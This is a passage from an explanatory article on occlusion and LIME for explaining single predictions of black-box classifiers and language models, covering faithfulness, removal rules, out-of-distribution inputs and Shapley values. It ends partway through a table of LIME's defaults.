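# LIME and Occlusion: Explaining Single Predictions of Black-Box Models and Checking Language Models' Explanations of Themselves

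## Black-box predictions and what a feature attribution says about them

Occlusion and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both remove parts of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Occlusion removes one part at a time, while LIME removes many random combinations and fits a simple model to the results. Researchers first used these methods on image and text classifiers and now also use them on large language models, partly to check the models' explanations of their own answers.

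A classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative might receive "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." and return "positive" with a probability of 0.97. The prediction may have depended mostly on "entertainment" and "education", and perhaps "rare", as a person would guess. It may instead have depended mostly on "Offers", if most of the training reviews that opened with that word happened to be favourable. Nobody can tell which words mattered by reading the sentence or, if the classifier is a large neural network, by inspecting the model.

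A *black-box model* is one that people can query but whose inner workings they cannot see or cannot understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, from functions that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret but not very complicated. Going by its documentation, Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. Occlusion and LIME require only that the user can choose inputs and see the model's outputs, which is roughly how Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

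A *post-hoc explanation* is an explanation of a model produced after training, without changing the model. Occlusion and LIME produce *feature attributions*, which give each part of the input a score for its contribution to one prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a model *F* and an input *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) as a vector (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ is the contribution of *x*ᵢ to the prediction *F*(*x*), relative to a baseline input *x*′. The definition includes a baseline because people who hold a cause responsible for an outcome compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For an image, the baseline could be a black picture. For text, the simplest way to represent a word's absence is to delete it.

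A *part* is the unit that the method keeps or removes, such as a word, a sentence, a patch of an image or a column of a table. It need not be the unit the model computes with. A classifier may turn every word into a long vector of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and an attribution can still assign scores to the words. A *mask* is a list with a one for each part kept and a zero for each part removed. Counting the full stop, the review has nine parts, and the mask 110111111 removes "rare", leaving "Offers that combination of entertainment and education." Nine parts allow 2⁹ = 512 masks, few enough to try them all. A review of a hundred words allows about 10³⁰, so a practical method can try only some of them.

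The *model score* is the number whose change the attribution explains. For a classifier it is usually the probability of one class, and for a language model it may be the log-probability of an answer. The choice of score determines what positive and negative weights mean. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" get positive weights, and "no fatigue" gets a negative one because it is evidence against flu.

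This kind of attribution shows where the evidence is in the input but not how the model used it. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps that look essentially the same, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first would probably be reassured about the classifier, which is why Rudin objects to demonstrations that show only the correct class.

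### One prediction or the whole model

The attribution for the film review is a *local* explanation. It covers one prediction and has to match the model's behaviour only on similar inputs, in practice the same review with some words missing. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a lot globally but hardly at all in a given case, or the reverse.

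In a second paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained the predictions of two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on single words, which gives each word a fixed weight, so "bad" shifts the prediction in the same direction in every sentence. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text in sequence. For the LSTM, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because only the two together produced the positive prediction. These weights are a reasonable account of this sentence, but a reader who applied them to the model in general would wrongly conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

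Collecting many local explanations doesn't automatically fix this. A flexible model can use the same word differently depending on the words around it, so local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, as Ribeiro and colleagues concede.

### Faithful and plausible

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two. In the film review, an attribution that highlights "entertainment" and "education" will look right whatever the classifier did. If the classifier relied only on "Offers", an attribution that put all its weight on that word would be faithful, even though it would look wrong.

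Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning and acts on it. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't prevent this, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

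An explanation can still be tested against the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is a usable test, but an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its computation. Rudin again uses the prediction of reoffending as an example. In the American data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race could reproduce another model's predictions quite accurately even if the other model never received race as an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Occlusion and LIME are less prone to this error because they alter the inputs to the model itself, and changing a column that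 the model never uses doesn't change its score.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and whether that is faithful enough for its intended use.

### Why treat the model as a black box

A *model-agnostic* method works on any model because it uses only inputs and outputs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that some post-hoc methods apply only to certain kinds of model. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for model-agnostic methods, and their first reason is accuracy. Even leaving negation aside, the vocabulary of film reviews is too large for a short set of rules or a small decision tree to do well, so people will use complicated models and will need explanations that work on them.

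Separating the explanation from the model also lets people choose the form of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. The separation also makes models comparable. The logistic regression and the LSTM have almost nothing in common inside, yet both explanations of "This is not bad." are bar charts over the same four words. A company that replaces one model with the other can keep the format its staff already know. Ribeiro and colleagues allow exceptions when the law requires an exact explanation, or when a simple model on a few well-chosen features is just as accurate.

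Rudin thinks the exception covers most decisions that matter. Her target is high-stakes use, in courts and hospitals above all, and her recommendation is to build models that people can read in the first place. The best-known evidence is a rival to COMPAS that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

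- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and otherwise predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, and the error rates of the two are similar. Rudin reports much the same from a project on power failures in New York City, where different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance, and where being able to interpret the results, and then fix the data, brought significant gains.

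She also argues that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is incorrect, and the user doesn't know which.

Rudin disagrees with Ribeiro and colleagues less than it seems, because they also say that a completely faithful explanation is often impossible short of a full description of the model. They claim only that the explanation should hold near one input. Rudin's 90% figure describes a second model meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, so it doesn't apply directly to a local explanation. Her underlying worry still applies, since a local explanation can also be wrong without any outward sign. Her evidence on accuracy is harder to extend to other kinds of data. It comes mainly from tables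 whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. Her case therefore looks strong for bail decisions but much weaker for free text.

Many organisations could not follow her advice. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that companies tend to use an existing general-purpose model and think about explanations later, often because they lack the expertise to build an interpretable one. Models considered interpretable have also disappointed. Researchers once read attention weights, the numbers by which some networks weigh parts of their input, as explanations, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking.

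In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models by training Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that routes much of its computation through concepts with human-readable labels. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10% of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times more computation in training. Its training also included many texts with words masked out, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. An ordinary model isn't trained this way, so deleting a word may produce an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the training data. The change in the score may then reflect the strangeness of the text more than the importance of the word. This objection applies to both occlusion and LIME.

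Gradient methods calculate how much a model's score would change if each input value changed by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) did this for every pixel of an image with a single backward pass through the network. That pass needs the model's internal weights and activations, which the owner of a closed commercial model does not share, so someone who has to explain such a model's output cannot use these methods.

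Someone who can't see inside a model has to get an attribution by changing the input and running the model again. Attribution methods that do this are called *perturbation methods*. Casper and colleagues consider them a poor substitute for inside access. They warn that such explanations are frequently misleading and can miss the causal links between input and output, and they want auditors to see the weights.

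### When the model writes the explanation

A language model can also be prompted to explain its own prediction, and the explanation it writes is called a *self-explanation*. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the review about entertainment and education and asked it to score every word and punctuation mark from −1 to 1, then classify the review. ChatGPT scored "entertainment" and "education" at 0.75, "Offers" and "rare" at 0.5, and everything else at zero, and labelled the review positive. This list has the form of a feature attribution and is easy to produce. It is plausible because it is close to what a person would have guessed, but that doesn't show whether it is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a model has any access to the process behind its own prediction.

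When a language model lists the words that mattered to its prediction, the list can be checked against LIME or occlusion scores, which serve as a *reference attribution*. Comparing the list with words highlighted by people would test only its plausibility, and there is no complete record of the model's true reasons to compare it with. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar substitute, the single word that an attribution method ranks highest, because fully faithful explanations are unavailable. However, LIME and occlusion both work by removing words, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. If the list and the reference disagree, either could therefore be wrong.

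## Occlusion: removing one part of the input at a time

To compute occlusion scores, the user divides the input into parts, decides what will take the place of a removed part, runs the model once on the full input and once more for each part with that part removed, and then subtracts. The score of part *i* is

*a*(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*),

where *x* is the input and *f* is the model score. A positive *a*(*i*) means that the model score fell without the part, and a negative one means that it rose. Papers on text often call this method *leave-one-out*. An input with *n* parts takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, so the nine-part film review takes ten.

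In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, a filler symbol normally used to make texts equally long, the probability fell to 0.890. The comma's score is therefore 0.979 − 0.890 = 0.089. This is high for a comma, and Kim and colleagues attribute it to the padding token.

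Kim and colleagues measure the model's score in log-odds, log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of as the probability *p*. On this scale the comma scores about 2.5, while the same 0.089 fall in probability from a starting point of 0.5 would score only about 0.5. The choice of scale doesn't change the ranking of parts within one input, because every subtraction starts from the same *f*(*x*) and log-odds always rise with probability. It can change the ranking of words from different inputs.

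When a model outputs text, the length of the text can also affect the occlusion score. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies occlusion to the record of an AI agent's earlier steps. It removes one component of the record and measures how much the log-probability of the agent's next action falls, averaged over the action's tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes). Without the averaging, longer actions would tend to produce larger scores.

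A very small patch may hide too little of an image to affect the prediction, while a very large one can't show which part of the image mattered. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a gradient-based method, computed occlusion maps for a picture of a cat using square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and described 35 pixels as a good balance between a sharp map and a smooth one. The number of runs depends on how far the patch moves each time. On an image 224 pixels square, a 7-by-7 grid of patches takes 50 runs, but sliding a 35-pixel patch one pixel at a time takes more than 36,000.

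### From tables to images and text

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published an early general version in 2008, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe how it works. The contribution of one feature value, such as a passenger's sex or ticket class, is the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when that feature takes other values. Most classifiers for tables can't process a row with a column missing, so the method fills in other values and averages the predictions.

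Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to neural networks for images. They wanted to know whether a classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, which produced a heat map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball".

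Zeiler and Fergus also looked at the feature inside the network that responded most strongly to each image. In a photograph of a car, this feature responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on a wheel. Someone who looked only at the strongest feature would have misjudged what the prediction depended on. Occlusion avoids this mistake because it measures the effect on the output directly. They conclude that the model does locate objects, but their three photographs are too few to establish how often this holds, though they do illustrate the method.

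Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They averaged this change over the reviews containing each word, so the scores describe a model's general behaviour more than any one prediction. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in an LSTM that reads text in both directions, 32 in one that reads only forwards and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. The models rank in the same order by accuracy at assigning reviews to five grades (52.6%, 50.1% and 45.3%). Li and colleagues infer that LSTMs are better at focusing on words that carry sentiment. Part of the gap in scores may come from the measure, because a relative change divides by the original log-likelihood, which is close to zero when a model gives the correct label a high probability.

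The negative scores were more useful for finding mistakes. Since Li and colleagues scored the correct label, a negative score identifies a word that misled the model. One of the worst was "revelatory" (−0.90) in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Others were "skip" in a recommendation to skip work and see the film, and "bonehead" in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The models had learned what these words usually imply and had trouble when the context changed their meaning.

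Occlusion is still used in much the same form. In *AISA*, Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026) built classifiers that assign standard codes to reports of workplace accidents. The codes cover the kind of event, the source and nature of the injury, and the part of the body affected. An existing language model converts the whole report into a list of 768 numbers, and a small network predicts each code from that list. None of the numbers corresponds to a particular word, so Smetana and colleagues score each word for each code by deleting the word, converting the shortened report again and recording the drop in the probability of the predicted code. They use the scores only for exploration.

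### What takes the place of the missing part

There are several ways to "remove" a part of the input, and the occlusion score depends on which one the user chooses. The formula compares the original input with the altered input, and each method alters it differently.

| Removal rule | Usual kind of input | The score compares the original with |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the part | text | a shorter text |
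| Insert a mask, padding or "unknown" token | text | a text of the same length with a marked gap |
| Cover the part with a grey, random or blurred patch | images | an image with one region hidden or out of focus |
| Insert the average value | tables | a case that is typical in one respect |
| Insert one plausible alternative from a generative model | text, images | one realistic variation |
| Average the predictions over many plausible alternatives | text, images, tables | the expected prediction if the part were unknown |

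Deleting "not" from "This is not bad." leaves "This is bad.", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the score measures the effect of reversing the opinion. Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves a visible gap that a reader might fill with "not", "very" or "too", so the score measures the effect of not knowing the word. Both effects are reasonable to measure, but the two scores need not be similar.

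Deletion also shortens the text and shifts the positions of all the later words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations insert a placeholder for this reason. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried leaving the words in place and changing the model's attention mask, which determines which tokens the network ignores. This requires control over the model's internal inputs, which a company selling access to a closed model may not provide.

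Images offer more ways to hide part of the input. Zeiler and Fergus covered a patch with plain grey, while Zhou and colleagues filled it with random pixels in 2014, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) recounts. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. It blurs image regions and replaces words in the question with padding tokens. A blurred region keeps its colours and rough shapes, so the change in the model's score reflects only the loss of detail, whereas a padding token removes the word completely. Comparing an image region's score with a word's score would therefore be uneven.

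For tables, replacing a feature with its average value can give a different score from averaging the model's predictions over all the feature's values. Suppose an insurer's model gives a risk of 0.5 to drivers under 25 or over 75 and 0.1 to everyone else. For a driver aged 20, replacing the age with the average of 45 lowers the risk to 0.1, so age scores 0.4. If a quarter of all drivers are in the two high-risk groups, the average prediction over all ages is 0.2, so age scores 0.3. The scores differ because the driver is compared with a 45-year-old in the first case and with someone of unknown age in the second.

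Realistic alternatives take more work. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that rely on backgrounds, such as water behind a bird, using datasets in which they could keep the bird and change only the scenery. They discarded an image if the edit had failed, altered anything else or left conspicuous traces, and they kept only cues whose removal lowered the class score by more than a set threshold. They then replaced the network's internal values at the cue's location with values from the edited image. This undid most of the cue's effect in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the information had spread to other locations. Masking a region deep inside a network can therefore miss an influence that removing the region from the image would reveal.

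Kim and colleagues developed the averaging rule for text and called it *input marginalisation*. They ask BERT, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words, how likely each word in its vocabulary is at the position in question. They run the classifier with each candidate in place and average the results, weighted by likelihood:

*f*(*x* without *i*) = Σ *p*(*w* | rest of the text) · *f*(*x* with *w* in position *i*).

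In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", replacing a comma with "not" would lower the probability of a positive review to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so this replacement adds about 0.001 to the comma's score.

Averaging over alternative words can reveal effects that other rules miss. Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the negative label in a negative review that also contained "disappointing", because the alternatives to "bit" include stronger words such as "very". Replacing "bit" with a padding token did not show this.

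Averaging over BERT's candidate words can also hide nearly all of a word's effect. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) give the example of "hot air balloons", where BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the original sentence makes up almost all of the average. The other candidates have a combined probability of 0.0003, and none can change the classifier's probability by more than 1, so "hot" cannot score above 0.0003 on the probability scale. This holds for every classifier, even one that uses only the word "hot". When Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, the scores of such words stayed close to zero.

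Pham and colleagues call these scores unfaithful, and they are right if the user wants to know which words the classifier used. But the scores do correctly measure how much a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies, and "hot" adds nearly nothing before "air balloons". A reader who doesn't know which removal rule produced a score can easily confuse the two quantities.

### Inputs unlike the training data

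Most removal rules produce off-distribution inputs. Kim and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on such inputs whatever is missing, so unimportant tokens look important. They believe this explains why the comma looked important. In their test on 500 film reviews, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.175 on average when padding tokens replaced them and 0.053 with input marginalisation. This is suggestive, but a classifier may really use a word that people consider neutral, so the test is closer to one of plausibility than of faithfulness.

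For a single trained model, Hase and colleagues are unconvinced by the usual objection that the score may have fallen because the input was strange. The user replaced part of the input and the model's output changed, so the replacement caused the change. Training on such inputs would have produced a different model, which would have reacted differently.

Their own objection is that the score depends on things unrelated to what the model learned. They imagine training BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary and then explaining its predictions by replacing each word with the mask token. Each score is the prediction for a word minus the prediction for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The mask token's prediction depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. If one training run gave the mask token 0.5 and another gave it 0.9, then "excellent",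 at 0.95 in both, would score 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. People expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from its data, but these scores would partly reflect chance.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much several removal rules disturb a model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. Every rule was applied to the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from the rule.

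The attention mask and the mask token did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews, and replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Averaging over plausible words, which should produce the most natural text, was often more than ten points worse than the best rule. This last result may be due more to the measure than to the rule. When most of a review is missing, the words BERT supplies can express an opinion that the review did not, and the classifier may give a wrong answer even though the sentence is natural.

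The most effective remedy was to train the model on partial inputs too. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on partial inputs, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. This is a good option for someone about to train a classifier, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, since the retrained version may make its predictions differently.

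The evidence for natural replacements is weaker than the argument for them suggests. Kim and colleagues tested their scores by replacing the highest-scoring words first and measuring how fast the predicted probability fell. Input marginalisation beat both padding and "unknown" tokens, but the test replaced words with suggestions from BERT, just as input marginalisation does, and the comparison didn't include plain deletion. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with deletion included and with two versions of the test. The numbers below are areas under the falling probability curve, where lower is better.

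| Data | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews | deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs | replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs | deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. The original result therefore doesn't show that input marginalisation is more faithful. Tests that evaluate explanations by removing words have this problem in general.

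Pham and colleagues also retrained the classifier after deleting the highest-scoring words from every example. The better the scores, the less accurate the new classifier should be. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for words chosen by deletion and 76.2% for words chosen by input marginalisation, a small but statistically significant advantage for deletion. The other comparisons of this kind showed no significant difference. Across three datasets and four tests that they considered unbiased, they found no evidence that input marginalisation was better. One reason they give is that losing a single word barely affects a classifier's accuracy, which leaves little for natural replacements to improve.

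They got a different result for LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. Filling those gaps with BERT's best guesses consistently improved LIME's scores in the retraining tests, although it did not make LIME's explanations match the words people had highlighted more closely. This fits the large differences Hase and colleagues found when they removed 20% to 80% of a text. Strange inputs seem to be a minor problem for occlusion on single words and a serious one for methods that remove many words together. The evidence comes from BERT-sized classifiers on mostly short texts, so it is weaker support for deleting whole passages from a large language model's input.

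Natural replacements also require a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, and each would need its own run of the classifier. Kim and colleagues ignored candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001, which left an average of 791 runs per word and hardly changed the scores. A review of twenty words would still need almost 16,000 runs, compared with 21 for deletion. The scores also depend on the language model. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier was the same.

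### Words that back each other up

Occlusion has another weakness, which would remain even if every partial input were perfectly natural. Suppose a text has three words, *a*, *b* and *c*, each either present (1) or absent (0), and the model score is

*f* = 0.2 + 0.6·(*a* OR *b*) + 0.1·*c*.

The OR term equals 1 if at least one of *a* and *b* is present. They might be two words of praise, either of which is enough for a positive classification. A second model has AND in place of OR, so *a* and *b* have an effect only when both are present, like "not" and "bad" in "This is not bad." There are eight possible masks for three words.

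| Mask (*a*, *b*, *c*) | *f* with OR | *f* with AND |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 011 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 110 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 001 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 010 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Occlusion uses only the first four rows. In the OR model, removing *a* leaves the model score at 0.9 because *b* is still there, so *a* scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and *b* scores 0 for the same reason. Removing *c* lowers the model score to 0.8, so *c* scores 0.1. It appears to be the only word that matters, even though removing *a* and *b* together would lower the model score by 0.6.

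In the AND model, removing either *a* or *b* lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so each gets 0.6, and *c* again gets 0.1. These scores add up to 1.3, but removing all three words lowers the model's score by only 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Occlusion has counted the joint effect of *a* and *b* twice. In the OR model, it missed their joint effect entirely, so the scores add up to 0.1 instead of 0.7. The scores are guaranteed to add up to the change from removing all the words only when each word adds a fixed amount regardless of the others.

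The four rows don't contain the information needed to fix this. A model with the formula 0.8 + 0.1·*c*, which ignores *a* and *b*, would give the same four results as the OR model. An occlusion score of zero therefore means only that removing that one part doesn't change the prediction. A score can also be zero because the model's own score is too coarse to show a small change, a problem Huang and colleagues had when they computed occlusion on the confidence values ChatGPT reported.

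This matters when a text repeats itself. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a language model took an answer from the documents in its prompt or already knew it. The method removes each passage in turn and measures the fall in the log-probability of the answer. A passage counts as a source if its share of the total fall is at least average. If no removal lowers the log-probability, the method attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge. This could easily go wrong when two passages state the same fact, because removing either one would change little, and the model would seem to have answered from memory when it had read the answer in both passages.

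Kononenko, who had helped introduce the one-at-a-time method in 2008, was among those who pointed out its flaw. Štrumbelj and Kononenko imagine asking someone who knows logic for the value of "1 OR 1". If the questioner hides either value alone, the answer is still 1, so the explanation would be that neither value had anything to do with the answer.

To fix this, they look at every subset of the parts and divide the total effect using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. One way to compute it is to add the parts one by one, record how much each changes the model score, and average over all possible orders. In the OR model, whichever of *a* and *b* is added first raises the score by 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.3. In the AND model, the second of the two to be added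 raises the score by 0.6, so each again gets 0.3. With *c* at 0.1, the values sum to the total effect of 0.7 in both models.

The Shapley value solves the problem of the totals, but it gives the same scores to two models that work in opposite ways. LIME does too, if every mask counts equally. Occlusion gives them different scores, 0 in one case and 0.6 in the other. It is the better choice for someone who wants to know whether correcting one disputed entry in a loan application would change the decision, because only that entry will change. But its zeros would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the decision rested on.

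Li and colleagues handled combinations by searching for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. If the toy classifier's threshold is 0.5, the smallest set in the OR model is *a* and *b* together, while in the AND model either word alone is enough. Checking every set is impossible for a long text, so they trained a second model to choose which words to delete and rewarded it for changing the label with few deletions. They tested this on hotel reviews averaging 120 words, with two classifiers that rate aspects such as rooms and service. Changing an LSTM's rating took more deletions than changing the other classifier's, and the deleted words sometimes concerned a different aspect of the hotel. That could mean the LSTM relied on irrelevant passages, as Li and colleagues think, but the search was approximate and may have deleted more words than necessary.

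All of these remedies take more computation than occlusion. Occlusion takes 101 runs of the model for a text of a hundred words, and removing every pair of words as well would take another 4,950. Removing every subset would take far too many runs, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the Shapley value from a random sample. Even one run per part can be too many when a prompt contains thousands of tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the occlusion scores of all tokens without a separate run for each one. The algorithm gradually weakens tokens through the attention mask and passes information both forwards and backwards through the model, which requires access to the model's internals. It still estimates the effect of removing one token at a time, so two tokens would still score zero if either one could stand in for the other.

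## LIME: fitting a simple model to many partial inputs

Occlusion can score two words as zero when either one alone is enough to support the prediction, because it never removes both at once. LIME runs the model on many random masks, usually a few thousand, and some of these remove both words. It then fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that predicts the model's score from the mask alone. The surrogate is usually linear, with one coefficient per part, and these coefficients are the attribution. *Green LIME* (2025) counted more than 1,000 articles with LIME's full name in the title, abstract or keywords by December 2024.

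### How the algorithm works

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method in general terms, and the details are in the accompanying software package, lime. For text, the package treats each distinct word as a part and deletes all occurrences of a repeated word together. It splits the text at spaces and punctuation, so "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." has eight parts, not counting the full stop. Users can choose to score each occurrence separately, but the documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order. Language models use word order, so the default suits older classifiers better.

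The package then draws random masks, 5,000 by default. For each mask, it picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses which words at random. The mask 10100101 turns the review into "Offers rare entertainment education." The package runs the model on each shortened text and records the model score. The original text is always one of the samples.

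Each sample also gets a weight, which is larger the closer the sample is to the original:

π = exp(−*D*² / σ²).

*D* is the distance between the sample and the original, and σ is the *kernel width*, which determines how fast the weight falls with distance. For text, *D* is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones, which depends on the angle between the two lists. It works out as 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept, so only the number of missing words matters. With the package's default width, a version of the eight-word review has a weight of 0.97 if one word is missing, 0.50 if four are and 0.04 if seven are. (The package takes the square root of the exponential, so its width is the paper's σ divided by √2.)

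People can't make sense of hundreds of coefficients, so LIME usually limits the explanation to *K* parts. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero. They relax the penalty until *K* parts have non-zero coefficients, then fit an ordinary weighted regression on those parts. If the user wants six parts or fewer, the package by default instead adds them one at a time, each time choosing the part that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits all the parts at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. In both cases, it fits the final surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients slightly towards zero.

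LIME outputs a list of parts with their coefficients. If "entertainment" has a coefficient of 0.2, the surrogate predicts a model score 0.2 higher when the word is present. The surrogate also has an intercept, which is its prediction for a text with every word removed.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) ],

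with *L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

- *x* is the input and ξ(*x*) is its explanation.
- *f* is the model score and *g* is a candidate surrogate.
- *G* is the set of surrogates that LIME may choose from, here all linear ones.
- *z*′ is a mask, and *z* is the partial input that the mask produces. The black-box model receives *z*, while the surrogate receives only *z*′.
- π(*z*) is the weight of the sample.
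- Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

*L* adds up the surrogate's squared errors, weighting each by how similar the partial input is to the original, so an error on a nearly complete text counts for much more than the same error on a text with one word left. For text and images, Ω is zero if at most *K* coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which makes *K* a strict limit. Finding the best *K* parts exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and a text of a hundred words has about 17 trillion sets of ten, so LIME uses an approximation such as the Lasso.

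The objective allows other choices of *G*, such as small decision trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues use only linear surrogates. Most of the computing time goes to running the model on the samples. In 2016, with 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

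### Text, images and tables

The regression is much the same for every kind of data, but the masks mean different things. These are the package's defaults:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | a distinct word | a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels | the value of a column, or the quarter of the data it falls in |
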